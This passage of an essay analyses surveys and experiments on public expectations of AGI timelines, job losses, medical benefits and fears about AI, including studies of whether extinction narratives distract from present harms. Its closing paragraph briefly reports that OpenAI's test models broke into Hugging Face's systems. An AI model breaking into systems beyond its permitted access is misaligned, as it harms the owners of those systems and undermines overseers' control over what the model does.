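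These answers are inconsistent. AGI, on most definitions, is roughly human-level AI, so the two should have had similar dates, with superintelligence later than both. Respondents received definitions of "sentience" and "large language models" but had to work out the meaning of AGI for themselves. To someone new to the term, "general intelligence" may suggest something that can talk about any subject, which ChatGPT already did. Agüera y Arcas came to a similar view after years of working on these systems.

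The researchers counted answers that a kind of AI already existed as zero years, which may also have lowered the AGI figure. Leaving out people who said "never", the median for sentient AI was ten years among those who still expected it, but five when the count included the 20% of respondents who thought it had already arrived. If many people thought AGI had arrived, their zeros would have lowered its median in the same way. The two-year figure is therefore poor evidence that Americans expected machines to match people by 2025, and better evidence that "AGI" meant little to them.

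Americans had given early dates before ChatGPT as well. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. People with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates. Specialists still give later dates than the public did then. Their median for AGI is 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

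*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that gives a very different impression. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults responded. They said whether AI would bring about each of six outcomes, and those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected it.

| Outcome | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
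|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI does all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 24% | 66% |

Much of the contrast with AIMS comes from the people who answered "never". The median Swedish respondent expects AI to do all jobs as well as humans in 11 to 15 years if those people are excluded, but the median answer is "never" if they are counted. A headline about when "the public" expects AGI can therefore be badly misleading if it leaves them out.

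The wording of the questions affects these answers too. More Swedes expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every type of job as well as people, although a superintelligence ought to be able to do most jobs. Perhaps "all types of jobs" made respondents think of priests, hairdressers and nurses. AI researchers also gave far later dates when Grace and her colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues make this comparison and add that people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

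The closest poll from 2026 was conducted by YouGov (2026) between 31 March and 2 April. It asked 1,099 American adults how AI compares with people who do various tasks professionally and how it will compare in ten years, but it did not ask for a date. The table combines the "much better" and "somewhat better" answers.

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
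| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Providing customer service | 18% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Most of these differences are too small to mean anything alone in a sample of this size. Together, they show that after three years of hearing that AGI was close, Americans expected AI to improve noticeably at driving and medical diagnosis and hardly at all at research or running a company. None of the 22 tasks had a majority who expected AI to be better than professionals in ten years. Many people probably have no settled timeline. When asked for a number of years, they give a small one, but when asked about particular jobs, they imagine something much like the present.

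### Fewer jobs, better medicine

Americans are much more certain about jobs. In the same poll, 64% said AI would reduce the total number of jobs in the country and 7% said it would increase it. A February poll by YouGov (2026) for the Economist had found 63% and 7%, much the same as in September 2025. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that about 70% expected cuts.

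Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 79% expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. YouGov's question did not specify a period. It also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, which may account for some of the gap.

The public has therefore accepted the displacement narrative's conclusion that jobs will be lost, but mostly not its premise that AI will outperform people. Only 18% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was better than professionals at customer service, and 48% thought it was worse. People who think it is worse can still consistently expect call centres to lay off staff, since a company may accept worse service if it is cheap enough. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that, in a May poll of 2,064 adults, large majorities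 believed AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers and to gain power. Smaller majorities believed the companies were encouraging its use for scientific and medical advances.

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the spring YouGov poll, 41% of employed people expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would eliminate their job or cut their hours or pay. More than half were not concerned. This lower worry may be realistic. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict a national loss while nine in ten workers kept their jobs. It also fits the payroll data, which show no widespread displacement so far.

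Gallup found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expect job losses rose from 62% to 75% in a year, still below the 84% among those aged 45 to 59. CBS News also found that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect losses, but Quinnipiac University found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation.

The transcendence narrative has had more limited success. More than four in five Swedes expected major medical breakthroughs, but only two in five thought AI would greatly improve living standards, about the same share as expected a very large rise in unemployment. Swedes have accepted the part of Amodei's vision that depends least on AGI. A new cancer drug could come from a narrow system such as AlphaFold, but universal plenty without work would require machines that can do nearly everything, and 72% of Swedes said such machines would never exist.

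In the 2023 AIMS survey, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. That number probably overstates the fear, because some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In the same survey, 71% agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI down, but 37% agreed with a reversed statement that they opposed it.

### Feelings about AI in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 16% of its February respondents expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be positive, 40% negative, and 31% equally positive and negative, while the rest were mostly unsure. Asked about AI's impact on them personally, 23% said positive and 31% negative. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

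Other pollsters got different numbers with different questions:

| Pollster | What people judged | Positive | Negative | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | Equally positive and negative: 31% |
| YouGov, March–April | Effects on society, no period given | 31% | 46% | Neither positive nor negative: 17% |
| Gallup, 2026 | More good than harm, or the reverse | 9% | 39% | Equal amounts of each: 52% |

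The share of optimists ranges from 9% to 31%, mostly because pollsters offer different middle options. Someone who likes chatbots but worries about jobs can tell Gallup that AI does equal amounts of good and harm. YouGov offered only "neither", which doesn't describe that view, so more people had to choose a side. Pessimists outnumber optimists whichever wording the pollster uses. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports figures similar to Pew's, with 17% expecting a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one.

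YouGov also asked people how they felt about advances in AI, letting them choose any number of words. The most common were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Fewer chose "hopeful" (23%), "scared" (23%) or "excited" (16%).

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened even as more of them use it. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, yet the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the past year. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47%.

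Americans are also much more sceptical than people in most other countries. Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) reports one explanation, that China, Japan and India tie AI to particular national problems, whereas the United States has no clear public account of what AI is for. Piper and Pearman found more hopeful stories in Chinese and Indian outlets, which is consistent with this explanation, though English-language news may differ from what most people in those countries read.

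### Does a nearer date worry people more?

People who warn that AGI is coming soon often assume that others will act once they see how little time is left. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 on 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group that got no forecast or to one of three groups that read about experts who expected "transformative AI" to replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. Everyone then estimated when machines would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

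Forecasts with nearer dates did not generally make people more worried or increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that readers of the forecasts thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but their expectations did not change much.

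Of the individual groups, only the one that read about 2060 showed a significant rise in worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a distant date more believable. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes this group as more worried about losing work within the next decade than the 2026 group, which is hard to explain if they took the 2060 date seriously. They may have remembered the list of threatened jobs and forgotten the year. The difference could also be due to chance, because with about 610 people in each group, two equally worried groups could easily differ by five percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

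Some respondents may have learned nothing new from the 2026 forecast. When they read it, 2026 was two years away, and the median estimate for AGI in the AIMS survey was also two years away. The control group had lived through more than a year of headlines about ChatGPT, so the experiment measured the effect of one more forecast. Menon and Zhang did not test whether trust in the forecaster matters, and a single survey cannot track how people's views change.

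Despite the lack of any effect on policy, in the spring of 2026 75% of respondents told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, and 65% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said that the government had done too little. People may want rules for AI companies without wanting a basic income, which many Americans oppose for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

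Critics say that talk about superintelligence and extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had made a similar complaint about the pause letter.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present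 harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should give present harms lower ratings than the control group does. The main effects of the extinction headlines were:

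| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 (weak evidence) |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 (weak evidence) |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
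| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

The headlines made extinction seem slightly more possible, by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the range. Only one result in the table suggests that they distracted people from present harms, a fall of 0.42 in how much participants thought those harms would matter, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual test of significance by luck, so they were right to correct for this and repeat the experiments. Participants in every group considered present harms, including bias, misinformation and job losses, more likely than existential ones.

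A writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously welcomed the finding in a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The writer objected to Hoes calling that risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but pointed out that a researcher with that attitude was unlikely to have slanted the study in favour of such worries.

The experiments do not fully answer the critics. Many critics worry about where money and political attention go, which ratings from individual readers cannot show. A reader can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The participants were volunteers from a paid research website who read a handful of headlines once, and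 years of such headlines might affect people differently.

### Whether the results from 2024 still hold

Both teams ran their experiments before AI agents were very useful and before anyone at OpenAI had announced an "AGI era". Menon and Zhang's finding that beliefs about automation are hard to change has held up fairly well since. Expectations of job losses barely moved in YouGov's polls between September 2025 and April 2026, even though Altman and Huang both said in those months that AGI had arrived. Gallup's figure rose six points in a year, and 13 among young adults. They may be reacting to their own search for work more than to any forecast, but none of these polls can show that.

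The proposed explanation for the weak effect of the 2026 forecast, that people in 2024 found such an early date implausible, may no longer apply. People might now take a similar warning more seriously because they have seen what agents can do, or less seriously because they read that AGI would come in 2026 and still have their jobs. Repeating the experiment with new dates would help to settle this.

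The polls with known dates were all taken before September 2026, when Brockman and Huang declared that AGI had arrived and Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread widely, so they cannot show whether those events changed anyone's mind.

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi could treat loss of control as a speculative harm and misinformation as a current one. That distinction has blurred now that OpenAI's test models have broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a headline about loss of control can be ordinary news. Their finding that worry about one risk does not displace worry about another may well still hold, because it did not depend on which risk seemed closer. The low rating of existential risks is more likely to have changed, because it did depend on how close those risks seemed.
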